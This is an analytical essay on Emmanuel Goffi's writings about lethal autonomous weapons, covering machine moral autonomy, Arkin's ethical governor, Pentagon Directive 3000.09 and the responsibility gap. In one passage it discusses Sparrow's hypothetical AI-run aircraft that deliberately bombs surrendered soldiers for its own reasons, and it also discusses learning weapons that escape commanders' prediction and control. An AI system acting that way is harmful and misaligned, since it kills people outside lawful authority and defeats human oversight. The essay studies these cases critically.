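# Emmanuel Goffi on lethal autonomous weapons

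## Goffi and the debate over autonomous weapons

Emmanuel Goffi is a philosopher of technology and former French Air Force officer who now works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Goffi earlier wrote about drones and armed robots, when lawyers, philosophers and diplomats were starting to argue over whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill. Goffi's writings on that question are few and mostly short. Several concern aircraft that a person flies and fires remotely. These raise different problems from weapons that pick their own targets, so an opinion about remotely piloted aircraft does not automatically apply to autonomous weapons.

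### The weapons and the terms

A lethal autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Stephen Goose (2014), in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, uses almost the same definition. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* ties the word "autonomous" to two "critical functions", target selection and engagement, both of which the weapon must perform without a human operator intervening. *Armes autonomes, un sursaut contre les "robots tueurs"?* (2026), from the French international relations institute Ifri, uses slightly looser wording, describing weapons that can select and strike a target without *direct* human intervention. The word "direct" leaves some room for argument about a commander who releases the weapon in a given area and then waits.

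The Samsung SGR-1, a fixed sentry robot for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, can be either a remote-controlled gun or a lethal autonomous weapons system, depending on its mode. It finds and identifies targets by day and night with cameras, infrared sensors and a laser rangefinder, and it can carry machine guns. In manual mode a soldier decides whether to shoot, while in automatic mode the robot fires on its own.

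A remotely piloted drone is an unmanned aircraft whose weapons a human operator fires from a distance. The standard example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, of which France had six in 2020. Its crew watches the aircraft's video at a ground station, decides what to attack and releases the weapon. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who is hopeful about autonomous weapons, treats the Reaper and the older Predator as systems with a human in charge in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. A drone may hold its course or altitude without help. This is technical autonomy, a machine's ability to act without immediate or continuous human control, and it does not affect who chooses the target.

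When Goffi began to write, nearly all the machines in the field were remotely piloted. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2011) counted 51 countries that had bought military robots or had programmes to develop them, and wrote that humans still piloted every armed robot in war, chose the targets and decided whether to use lethal force. That may be slightly overstated, because the Phalanx gun, which defends warships against incoming missiles and which 24 navies reportedly had, already left the decision to fire to a computerized radar system. But Phalanx shoots mainly at objects, and many people who object to autonomous weapons do not object to it. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, for instance, would permit full autonomy in some such defensive systems while restricting it in lethal ones.

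The law of armed conflict and two of its principles, distinction and proportionality, come up throughout the dispute. This law, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of international rules on how states and armed groups may fight. *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare* (2020) singles out both principles. Distinction requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and proportionality prohibits damage beyond what the military advantage warrants.

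The responsibility gap is the alleged situation in which a machine does wrong and no human can fairly be held responsible. The argument goes back to *Killer Robots*, in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asked who should bear responsibility when an autonomous weapon takes part in an atrocity that would normally count as a war crime. Whether such a gap exists is part of the debate.

Meaningful human control is the demand that humans keep enough understanding of and power over each use of force to be answerable for it. The phrase does not specify how much is enough, which probably helps explain why people with quite different views can support it.

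The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty that bans these weapons before they come into general use. Human Rights Watch, Article 36, PAX and about a dozen other groups launched the campaign in 2013, according to an article in the journal Ethics & International Affairs. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that Sharkey co-founded, had already been active since 2009, and Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had raised the issue in 2010.

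Diplomats took up autonomous weapons in May 2014, when France organised the first multilateral meeting on them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026) explains that the treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026 to decide whether to open negotiations on an instrument governing these weapons. They left with a new timetable for talks. Olivier (2026) reports in *Qui décide de tuer quand une arme devient autonome ?* that any agreement will now wait until 2028, although the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules much earlier. Goffi's main articles on armed robots, from 2012 and 2013, predate this diplomatic process, which has not yet made them out of date.

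### From the Air Force to AI ethics

Goffi was a serving officer for most of the period relevant here. Sources differ on the length of service, though this does not affect the ethical arguments. Widely circulated biographies give 1992 as the starting year, while institutional ones give only a total. The University of Manitoba puts it at 25 years, and *Emmanuel Goffi*, a profile from the technology start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, puts it at 27. In E-International Relations' *Interview* of 2016, Goffi mentions "my twenty-two years in the French forces", which implies a start in about 1994. Both totals are consistent with service ending in 2019, counting 27 years from 1992 or 25 from 1994. A 1992 start is therefore plausible, and the sources may simply differ on which moment counts as the beginning.

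Goffi taught international relations, ethics and the law of armed conflict for five years at the École de l'air, the French Air Force Academy in Salon-de-Provence. He then spent two years as an analyst and research associate at the Air Force's Center for Aerospace Strategic Studies in Paris before moving to Canada. None of the biographies dates these moves, but his publications narrow them down. An article from April 2012 still lists him as a lecturer at the Academy, and by 2016 he was a research fellow at the University of Manitoba's Centre for Defence and Security Studies in Winnipeg. If the posts followed one another directly, he began teaching between 2007 and 2009 and did his Paris research between 2012 and 2016. He was therefore teaching the law of armed conflict to future officers while writing about machines that might one day have to comply with it.

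Goffi's doctorate, in political science at Sciences Po in Paris, also dates from these years. In the 2016 interview he describes a change of outlook that began before the doctorate, during earlier studies at Sciences Po. Military life had encouraged what he calls a "very static perspective", in which facts were presented as truths. A seminar on ethics in international relations, taught by his later supervisor Ariel Colonomos, led him to question this outlook, as did constructivism, which studies how people's shared perceptions become institutions and then guide what they do. The University of Manitoba's profile, from 2020 or later, still describes his current work as a constructivist treatment of AI ethics in "both civilian and military spheres". A constructivist will tend to ask where a moral standard came from and who holds it before asking whether a weapon meets it, so his work may not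 offer the plain verdict on killer robots that some readers expect.

By 2020 Goffi was directing the observatory on ethics and artificial intelligence at the Institut Sapiens, a Paris think tank. He went on to co-found and co-direct the Global AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit. According to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Global AI Ethics Institute*, it aims to draw attention to the cultural side of AI ethics and to prevent any one culture from dominating the subject. Goffi now works at Isep, an engineering school for digital technology in Paris. *Emmanuel R. Goffi*, a profile from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, lists him as professor-researcher in ethics applied to AI and head of the department that covers ethics and management.

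### The writings, in order

Goffi's earliest recorded contribution bearing on autonomous weapons is a 2010 talk in Berlin, at a workshop of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which was then drafting what became its Berlin Statement. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (2012) recalls presenting the first version and arguing that the rule "machines shall not decide to kill" could be the core of a treaty on robotic weapons. Goffi's presence shows an early interest and an acquaintance with the people who would go on to demand a ban, but not agreement with them, since speaking at the workshop did not mean signing its statement. The evidence of Goffi's own views starts in 2012.

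That evidence is "The morality of lethal autonomous machines", which CRUSER (2012) published in its April newsletter. CRUSER is a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, and the newsletter's readers were mostly American officers, engineers and defence researchers. In the article, which fills less than a page, Goffi argues that machines can have technical autonomy but not moral autonomy, the capacity to judge right and wrong and act on that judgment. George Lucas, a professor of ethics at the school, wrote a longer, largely supportive reply in the same issue. The article is the only text in which Goffi addresses lethal autonomous weapons systems by name and in his own words, so any account of his position must rely heavily on it.

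In 2012 The Economist also reported Goffi's view that the revolution in military robotics had an Achilles heel, the difficulty of finding a person to hold accountable when a robot blunders. Carnegie Council later reproduced the passage. It is a journalist's paraphrase and deserves less weight than the article, but it fits with Goffi's other writing at the time. Goffi's chapter "Leadership in a World of Blurred Responsibilities" came out the same year with the US Marine Corps University Press, and another, "There is No Real Moral Obligation to Obey Orders", followed in 2013. Both grew out of an interest in the morality of soldiers that goes back at least to a 2011 book on the French armed forces and morality, *Les armées françaises face à la morale*. Goffi was interested in responsibility inside a chain of command before turning to robots, or at least at the same time.

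Goffi published two articles on armed robots in 2013. One concerns "warbots", a word he had already used in the CRUSER piece. The other, "Robots de combat et morale : anticiper sur la responsabilité" ("Combat robots and morality: anticipating responsibility"), appeared in December in issue 29 of the Air Force review *Penser les ailes françaises*. The online contents list from IRSEM (2025), the French defence ministry's institute for strategic research, places it on page 28 under the name of Captain Goffi. The titles show that Goffi wrote about responsibility for armed robots and that the word "anticipate" was his own, but not what he concluded.

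The second article appeared in an issue that also included pieces on the legal questions raised by remotely piloted aircraft, on the social and ethical aspects of drones, and, by a lieutenant colonel, on humans teaching warrior ethics to machines. French officers were discussing drones and combat robots together, as stages of one development, and so was Goffi. In the same year he co-edited *Les drones aériens : passé, présent et avenir*, a collection of more than forty contributions on unmanned aircraft.

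Goffi's longest available statement on military technology is an interview with E-International Relations, an academic website. The interview is about drones, and covers the American drone programme, courage and sacrifice, and whether remote warfare makes wars more likely. Robots come up only in passing, usually in the phrase "drones and robots". Goffi says that international law, not ethics, is the tool for assessing drones objectively, but he is talking about weapons fired by a human. Readers can only infer whether he would say the same of autonomous weapons.

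Goffi wrote less about autonomous weapons after 2016. A June 2017 research report on Operation Barkhane, the French military intervention in the Sahel, describes tactical victories alongside strategic failure. Several papers for the Institut Sapiens in 2020 covered data as a strategic resource and the geopolitics of AI ethics. One of them, "Robots are not neutral", is about how robots affect human behaviour. Goffi then turned to whose values AI ethics expresses, with an article on cultural diversity in 2022 and a chapter on teaching AI ethics in Africa in 2023. In the same period Goffi coined the word "cosm-ethics" for ethical language used as decoration, without moral deliberation behind it.

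Sources differ on how complete Goffi's break with weapons research was. Creative Destruction Lab says Goffi's focus turned from lethal autonomous weapons to AI in general, and *Creating Ethical & Diverse AI*, the notes to a podcast interview on Podbean, also describes the weapons work as past. The author's note in Goffi's *Robots are not neutral* still describes research on robotics and AI "notamment dans le domaine de la défense" (particularly in defence). It seems most likely that Goffi moved away from military topics gradually after leaving the Air Force.

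Goffi's part in the debate seems to have faded a good deal. He still writes for the general press, and his contributor profile on the French news site Atlantico, *Emmanuel Goffi*, lists seven articles. But no statement of his on military AI from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, though the subject was rarely out of the news in those years. His views on the weapons diplomats are now discussing in Geneva have to be inferred from texts that are at least ten years old.

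## Whether a machine can make a moral decision

Goffi opens his 2012 article in CRUSER's newsletter by asking whether it would be morally right to design, build and deploy machines that can decide on their own to kill people. He never answers the question. He spends the rest of the page on what he considers the perplexing issue, the definition of autonomy, and distinguishes two senses of the word. Readers have to supply part of the reasoning themselves to work out whether he would let such machines kill.

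### Goffi's argument

Goffi starts from engineers' definition of autonomy as independence from control. This independence comes in degrees, up to the point where no human takes part in the decision. Goffi writes that even a machine at the top of this scale depends on its software and on the rules that guide it, so it stays under external control to some degree.

Goffi argues that moral conduct requires more than applying the relevant rules. He cites Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, psychologists who studied how children come to judge right and wrong, and holds that a moral agent must learn what is good and bad and then act intentionally, aiming at the good and resisting malevolent intentions. He adds Immanuel Kant's definition of autonomy, in which the will is "a law to itself", meaning that it binds itself to a principle instead of taking one from outside. Goffi believes machines have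 neither intentionality nor self-awareness, so he considers "moral autonomy" a misnomer for anything they do. He expects their technical autonomy to keep growing but sees no reason to demand moral autonomy as well.

Goffi makes two arguments here, one about outside control and one about missing mental capacities, and the second is stronger. Soldiers also follow rules that other people wrote, and nobody concludes that they have no morals. Soldiers have moral autonomy because they can examine a rule and refuse it. Goffi cared about this ability, judging by the title of his 2013 chapter, "There is No Real Moral Obligation to Obey Orders". A machine that could not refuse a rule for a reason of its own would lack moral autonomy, however loosely its makers controlled it.

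Goffi writes that robots are "unlikely" to think abstractly or to exercise Kantian autonomy, and a few lines later that the whole idea is a conceptual mistake. He can't hold both views, because calling something unlikely concedes that it is possible. Abstract thought is also no longer a safe example of what machines cannot do. Goffi asserts his central premise, that machines lack intentionality, without arguing for it, though this is forgivable in under a page.

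His remark about emotions is even weaker. He says that designers who leave emotions out of a robot deprive it of any chance of moral autonomy, but the reason he gives concerns learning and intention, not feeling. Kohlberg and Kant don't help him much, because Kohlberg's stages of moral development are stages of reasoning and Kant distrusted feeling as a motive.

### Arkin's robots without fear

Goffi aimed that remark at Ronald Arkin, who had argued that machines could be more ethical than people because they feel nothing and keep to their rules. Arkin makes the case more fully in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a text from 2013 or later. He argues that soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge, fear and frustration, and that better training and some 150 years of the law of armed conflict have not stopped them. A robot need not have these feelings. It also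 has no life to protect, so when it cannot tell whether someone is a fighter, it can hold its fire and risk destruction, which a frightened recruit may not do. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which may explain why the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", which the philosopher Peter Asaro, in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, describes as a system containing rules such as the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may fire). The governor predicts the consequences of the robot's next action and overrides it if it detects that someone would be wrongly killed. It can do this without understanding why killing a prisoner is wrong, as long as it can recognise a prisoner.

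Goffi's argument barely affects this proposal, because Arkin claims no moral agency for the robots. A note in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* says that the paper uses "autonomy" only in the roboticist's technical sense, not the philosopher's, which involves free will and moral agency. Arkin also requires only that the robots obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do in narrow situations, and a machine with no morals could do that. But he invites confusion by predicting that robots will outperform humans "with respect to moral behavior", and Goffi was right to object to that way of talking.

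Asaro's objection is more damaging, and it is practical. Someone has to interpret rules for the case at hand. Since the robot cannot, it will use the interpretation its designers chose beforehand, for situations they could imagine. Rules of engagement are sometimes vague or inconsistent even for people. Distinguishing between a frightened man defending his family and a member of an organised force takes social and linguistic understanding that Asaro thought no one could write down as rules. He also wonders whether a gun that will not fire at innocents makes its user more ethical, or just less likely to shoot them.

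Whether robots would break the law less often than soldiers is an empirical question, and Arkin had little evidence because his prototype had run only in simulation. Asaro likes the governor as a safety device for human operators, who would get a warning and have to override it before firing. This keeps most of the benefit without assuming that the machine performs better than the person.

### What Asaro thought

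Goffi names Asaro as one of the philosophers who claim that "warbots" can reach Kantian moral autonomy. He gives no reference, and Asaro's statements do not support his claim. In a 2009 interview with the magazine H+, which the blogger cathodetan (2009) reposted, Asaro called robots "a long way from being Kantian moral agents". He said that some of them choose actions by moral reasoning but do not come up with the morality themselves.

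Goffi may have had in mind an earlier and more speculative paper, Asaro's *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), which proposed a continuum from amoral machines to full moral agents. Near the bottom are robots whose decisions merely have moral consequences, as a roll of the dice might. Next come robots with a built-in ethical system, then robots that learn new ethical lessons or develop their own system. None of these is a full moral agent, which might also need consciousness, self-awareness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and the capacity to evaluate its own ethics. Asaro thought such a robot might "someday" be possible but expected great difficulties for the foreseeable future. He also warned that people who credited robots with moral agency too early would use it to avoid responsibility for their own actions.

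So Asaro left the possibility open, and Goffi mistakenly reported it as established. The mistake matters because it hides how much the two agree. They differ mainly over whether there is anything between a tool and a moral agent, and Asaro's scale seems more useful than Goffi's pair of categories. A robot that weighs civilian deaths against a stated value does something a vacuum cleaner does not, even if neither has a conscience.

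### Lucas's reply and the Pentagon's rules

In the reply that CRUSER published alongside Goffi's article, George Lucas argues that a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a cruise missile both have technical autonomy because they get past obstacles without supervision. But the missile does not change its mission on the way or object to its target, and the Roomba does not consider whether to shoot an intruder. Lucas sees no need for them to do so. It is enough, in Lucas's view, that armed machines carry out their missions safely and reliably in "highly scripted" settings and comply with the law of armed conflict. Lucas considers such compliance far simpler to engineer than ethics.

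The missile is an awkward example because a person chooses its target before launch, whereas a lethal autonomous weapons system makes that choice itself. Lucas's appeal to the law also leaves a moral judgment to be made. If a military installation has a school next to it, proportionality requires someone to weigh the children against the military value of the strike. Asaro doubts that any program could do this satisfactorily, because it depends on values that nobody can formalise.

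Lucas also attributes more to Goffi than the article contains. In the reply, Lucas contrasts Arkin with Noel Sharkey, who warns that increasingly complex autonomous machines will behave unpredictably and disastrously. Lucas then credits Goffi with reminding readers that both extremes are "preposterous", but Goffi's article does not mention Sharkey. Lucas also counts accountability for war crimes among the critics' needless worries, whereas The Economist reported the same year that Goffi saw it as the weak point of military robotics.

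Lucas ended by saying that the Pentagon's coming policy would probably follow Goffi's distinctions: only semi-autonomous platforms under human oversight would use lethal force, fully autonomous ones would carry non-lethal weapons at most, and no one would approve a system that identified targets and carried out missions independently. The Department of Defense issued the policy seven months later as Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

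Its default rules come close to the forecast. Semi-autonomous weapons may use lethal force, but an unmanned one that loses contact with its operator may attack only targets that an authorised person has already selected. Autonomous weapons under human supervision may defend crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, but they must not select people as targets. Other autonomous weapons may use only non-lethal means, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment.

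Lucas wrongly predicted that the Department of Defense would prohibit weapons outside these categories. The department allows them with approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive every requirement except the legal review. Goffi's distinction plays no visible part in the policy, which sorts weapons by their technical autonomy and their use, and requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Goffi could accept that the judgment must come from people, but the phrase does not specify how much judgment they must exercise, or when.

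The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept that phrase, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out. An anonymous official quoted by the Department of Defense called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". According to the department's announcement, the revision adds a requirement that weapons using AI conform to the department's ethical principles for AI. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version, and objected that it makes it easier for the United States to keep developing and acquiring autonomous weapons.

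Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observed in July that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Goffi had asked for a proper definition fourteen years earlier, and the dispute is still over technical autonomy, which he treated as the easy half of the problem. The Pentagon is not waiting for agreement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), and officials set near-term deadlines for it two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

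### One premise, opposite conclusions

Many supporters of a ban would agree with Goffi that machines cannot judge morally, and would say that this is why machines must not decide to kill. Stanford CIS's *Killer Machines and Sex Robots* reports Asaro's view that aiming a weapon and pulling the trigger are two moral acts that should never become fully autonomous. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* presents a Kantian version of the argument, in which respect is something that moral agents owe each other. A machine that is not a moral agent presumably cannot show that respect, however accurately it shoots. The defence analyst Paul Scharre replies that no tradition of war gives enemies a right to a dignified death. That is true, but it does not answer the Kantian objection, which is about who decides to kill rather than how people die.

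*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the APA, defends the weapons using the same premise as Goffi, that machines "are not morally autonomous in any sense". It argues that machines inherit their goals from people and so cannot commit war crimes, only malfunction or make mistakes. On this view, an autonomous weapon is one more tool, and the morality of using it belongs to the whole system of people and machines.

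The two sides disagree about a further premise, that only something capable of moral judgment may decide to kill. Someone who accepts it can use Goffi's distinction to argue for a prohibition, while someone who thinks lawful results and an accountable human are enough can use the distinction to argue for Lucas's reliable machines. Goffi commits himself to neither position. He sounds closer to Lucas when he says there is no reason to demand moral autonomy from robots and when he refers to "our attempts" to design armed autonomous platforms, but neither remark amounts to approval.

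That remark is open to challenge. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats it as a goal of good engineering to make military robots sensitive to the moral considerations in their field and responsive to human criticism and blame. Such robots would still fall short of Goffi's standard, because they would feel no pain and would have autonomy only within their own domain, but there might be good reason to require this sensitivity and responsiveness of them anyway.

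### Machines that learn

Goffi's claim that a robot running on software remains under external control suited machines whose programmers had written out the rules. In machine learning, engineers choose a training procedure and supply examples, and the procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows, and often nobody can state them. The system still depends entirely on its software, but this does not guarantee that a commander can predict roughly what the weapon will do or stop it, and commanders mean both when they talk about control.

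Even weapons that do not learn can fail in this way. Asaro recounts that in 2003 Patriot air-defence systems in automatic mode mistook a British Tornado and an American F-18 for enemy missiles and shot both down. In 2012 the Department of Defense told testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to test a system again after any change. It is hard to see how they could do this for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because it changes every time it learns.

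However, losing control of a machine does not make it a moral agent. Asaro denied in 2006 that learning ethical rules would be enough to make it one, and held that whoever designed the learning method would still be responsible for how well it worked. A weapon that learns may therefore lack moral judgment and also be beyond effective control. Goffi does not consider this combination in his article.

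The political theorist Toni Erskine offers a more exact test than Goffi's. She holds that a moral agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on the result. Consciousness and emotion are unnecessary, because states and companies can qualify without them. Machines lack "reflexive autonomy", which would require them to evaluate and revise the code that guides them and to be able to choose otherwise for reasons of their own. Training does not obviously supply this, since altering a system's parameters is very different from the system rejecting a rule because the rule is wrong.

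Erskine finds no existing machine that passes and takes no position on whether one ever will. This supports Goffi's view of present weapons without relying on the doubtful remark about emotions, and it treats moral autonomy in machines as something to look for rather than a contradiction in terms. Erskine also argues that it would be difficult to build a robot that is both truly autonomous and dependably ethical, because a machine that could choose for itself could also choose to break the laws of war. That is a good reason for armed forces not to want moral autonomy in their weapons, and a stronger one than Goffi gave.

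## Who answers for a killing, and what human control adds

Goffi's longest treatment of responsibility is the chapter "Leadership in a World of Blurred Responsibilities", in Connelley and Tripodi's *Aspects of Leadership* (2012). The chapter is about soldiers and the people who send them to war, not robots. Goffi holds that soldiers answer to morality as well as to law and that an order does not excuse them. He also holds that commanders, politicians and citizens share the responsibility, and that the soldiers' part in it does not relieve them of theirs.

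Goffi's example is an ambush on 18 August 2008 in the Uzbin valley, east of Kabul, where insurgents attacked a French patrol and ten French soldiers died. Families of the dead later went to court over how the army had prepared and led the mission. Although the insurgents did the killing, the families wanted someone on the French side to answer for the risk the patrol had run.

Each of Goffi's groups played a different part in this case. Officers decided how much reconnaissance and support the patrol would get, ministers decided that France would fight in Afghanistan, and voters had elected the people who appointed the ministers. A court can judge whether an officer took reasonable precautions, but it cannot try an electorate. The case also differs from most cases in the debate over autonomous weapons, where the dead are usually civilians or prisoners on the other side, whose families are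 much less likely to get to court.

### From soldiers to robots

Goffi extended the idea to machines in his two 2013 articles. The title "The Use of Warbots: A Matter of Moral Responsibility" places the moral problem in how people use the robots. "Robots de combat et morale", which IRSEM has put online, argues the point at length. Goffi writes that a robot is a tool like a dagger or an assault rifle, and that it is pointless to ask whether a tool is moral. He thinks the useful questions are who will develop, make, buy and operate the robots, who will decide to employ them, and in each case why.

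Goffi criticises Asaro for writing that technology can be just or unjust depending on the circumstances. He thinks this encourages people to blame the tool, as speeding drivers do when they cite what their car can do. The criticism seems unfair, since the circumstances presumably include what people choose to do with the technology. But Goffi is right to worry about such excuses, and he draws on three philosophers to develop the point.

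Emmanuel Levinas traced responsibility to the encounter with another person's face. An operator thousands of kilometres away has no such encounter, and Goffi borrows the term "moral buffer" for the effect of the screen between operator and target. Distance may make operators quicker to kill and governments quicker to use force. Goffi concedes that people dispute this, but says no one will be able to plead ignorance later, because everyone now knows of the risk.

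Goffi takes from Hannah Arendt the principle that nobody escapes responsibility by claiming to have been a cog in a machine. He applies it to designers, engineers and programmers, and to the political and military leaders who chose to use "ces aéronefs" (these aircraft). The word suggests he was thinking mainly of drones.

Goffi takes three conditions for responsibility from Hans Jonas, who wrote about the duties that technology creates towards future generations. The act must affect the world, the agent must control the act, and its consequences must be foreseeable within limits. Goffi considers it obvious that combat robots meet all three. He says that moral autonomy is not on the agenda and that the robots will remain "sous contrôle humain" (under human control) for a long time.

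The article's weak point is that Goffi assumes control and foresight, which an autonomous weapon puts in doubt. He mentions the debate over "killer robots" only to say that it would need an article of its own.

Goffi had sounded less confident a year earlier, in the remark about accountability that The Economist reported. The magazine's passage, reproduced in Carnegie Council's *The New Assassination Bureau* (2012), lists the programmer, the designer, the manufacturer, the overseer and the overseer's superiors, and says it is hard to tell which of them should answer. In 2013 Goffi's answer is, in effect, all of them. The two positions are compatible, because several people can share responsibility even when an investigator can't tell how much belongs to each, but the 2013 answer doesn't solve the earlier problem of deciding who should answer.

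### Sparrow's three suspects

Robert Sparrow takes up the case that Goffi put aside. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction or targeting error. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the machine does it.

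Sparrow thinks the question matters because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Fighters owe their enemy at least this much, and without it they treat the enemy like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he rules out any kind of weapon that typically does.

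The programmer is the first person who might be held responsible for a killing. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, summarise Sparrow's objection that once engineers build a system that learns from experience and adapts in ways nobody programmed, they can no longer predict or control what it does. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, reply that a learning robot still acts within limits its designers set, and that the designers should base those limits on the law of armed conflict. This answers part of the objection, but limits wide enough to make the robot useful in battle probably allow some terrible actions, and the designers may not know which.

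Responsibility is easier to assign for an ordinary malfunction. In October 2007 a robotic gun in South Africa malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers. Investigators of an accident like this can look for a defect and for whoever should have caught it, but Sparrow's aircraft has no such defect. Sparrow also argues that designers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility to whoever deploys it anyway.

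Sparrow compares the commander of an autonomous weapon to an officer whose subordinate disobeys. The officer answers for the order, not for the disobedience. Artillery is different, since a shell does not choose its target. Royakkers and Olsthoorn object that someone still has to plan the operation, set the limits and release the weapon. Their objection is convincing for a weapon like the Harpy, which, as the Blog of the APA explains, searches for enemy radars within a set area. The officer who picked the area can find out what is in it. The objection is less convincing for a weapon that learns, because it is fair to blame the officer only if they had some idea of what the weapon might do.

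In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a way round this called "blank check" responsibility. An officer of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does, and if nobody is willing, the military does not deploy the robot. This guarantees that there will be someone to charge. I doubt that it satisfies Sparrow, who asked whom one could *justly* blame, because agreeing to take the blame does not put a person at fault. The proposal's main merit is probably as a deterrent, since an officer whose career and liberty depend on the weapon has a strong reason to ask how it was tested.

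The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer or have its desires frustrated. If a robot ever could, its life would have moral value, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would only risk one such life instead of another.

Goffi would agree that the machine cannot answer for anything, because he denies it moral autonomy. Sparrow also excuses the two humans who might be blamed, on the grounds that the decision originates in the machine and reflects the machine's own ends. Goffi could reply that no machine has ends of its own. He never makes this argument, although he cites *Killer Robots* in the notes to his 2013 article. The reply would not be enough, because a weapon can be unpredictable without having ends of its own, and unpredictability already makes it harder to blame the humans.

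People who quote Sparrow's argument tend to forget that it is also limited: the full argument applies only to machines that act for reasons, and he does not claim that any existing weapon does. He says that weapons which are "autonomous" only in the sense of finding their own way to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

### Simpson and Müller's answer

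Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers, who are capable enough to act for themselves but not to take the blame. Simpson and Müller use the comparison to argue against him. They say Joseph Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is at least negligent, and negligent people are responsible for the results. They conclude that senior officers and politicians likewise remain responsible for what a nearly autonomous robot does.

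The Kony case is almost too easy, because unjust killing was the purpose of his campaign. Simpson and Müller notice this and add the case of a learner driver. Someone who lets a learner drive unaccompanied is negligent, even though there is nothing wrong with driving itself. I find this persuasive for weapons that nobody has tested properly, but less so for a weapon that passed every reasonable test and then did something terrible, because deploying it was not negligent.

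For such cases Simpson and Müller introduce a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a system ought to have, given its value, its cost and who bears the risk if it fails. An engineer who uses too much sand in a bridge's concrete is responsible when the bridge collapses. If the bridge meets its standard but is swept away by a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame. Suppose instead that an anti-malarial drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. Only figures for many patients, not one patient's hallucinations, can show that the drug has failed this standard. The company is still responsible for selling a product that it knows can do harm, even where it is not to blame.

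So they close Sparrow's gap but admit a "blameworthiness gap". They think some autonomous weapons could still be permissible, provided the weapons redistribute the risks of war fairly, and that governments should regulate design and manufacture. This seems to me the best reply to Sparrow, but its consequence is uncomfortable. The relatives of the soldiers in Sparrow's example might learn that the aircraft's error rate was acceptable. They would know who was responsible for the weapon, but nobody would have decided to kill those particular men for a reason that anyone could defend or condemn.

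Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, goes further and argues that the existing morality of war is enough to determine blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. If that is right, Sparrow's gap does not exist. Even so, someone would have to trace the blame through a long chain of companies, ministries and headquarters, which is the practical difficulty Goffi raised, according to The Economist.

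Goffi's account of shared responsibility mostly spreads the responsibility gap across many people instead of closing it. He gives good reasons why designers, officers, ministers and voters all have something to answer for, which is enough to defeat the excuse that the robot did it. But he gives no method for dividing the responsibility, and a voter's share is not the kind Sparrow was looking for. Arendt herself warned that where everyone is guilty, nobody is. Goffi worries more about the opposite mistake, blaming a single scapegoat and letting the institution off. Armies do make that mistake, and his account helps correct it, but it also needs to assign specific duties to specific people before the weapon is used.

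### What human control adds

Many people look to meaningful human control to supply this. The 2013 article does not use the phrase, and no direct statement by Goffi about it has turned up. His remark that robots would long remain under human control is a prediction, not a demand, and he does not say how much control would be enough. Royakkers and Olsthoorn wrote in 2018 that meaningful human control still lacked a satisfactory definition for killer robots.

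The simplest form of human control requires a person to approve each use of lethal force. Sparrow accepts that this would avoid the problem he raises in the short to medium term, but he doubts it would last, because the pace of battle keeps rising and the operator would slow the system down. Goffi's "moral buffer" points to a different weakness, which is that a person may approve a strike without taking in what it will do. Royakkers and Olsthoorn also want operators to be vividly aware of what is at stake, which requires much more than giving them the power to approve a strike.

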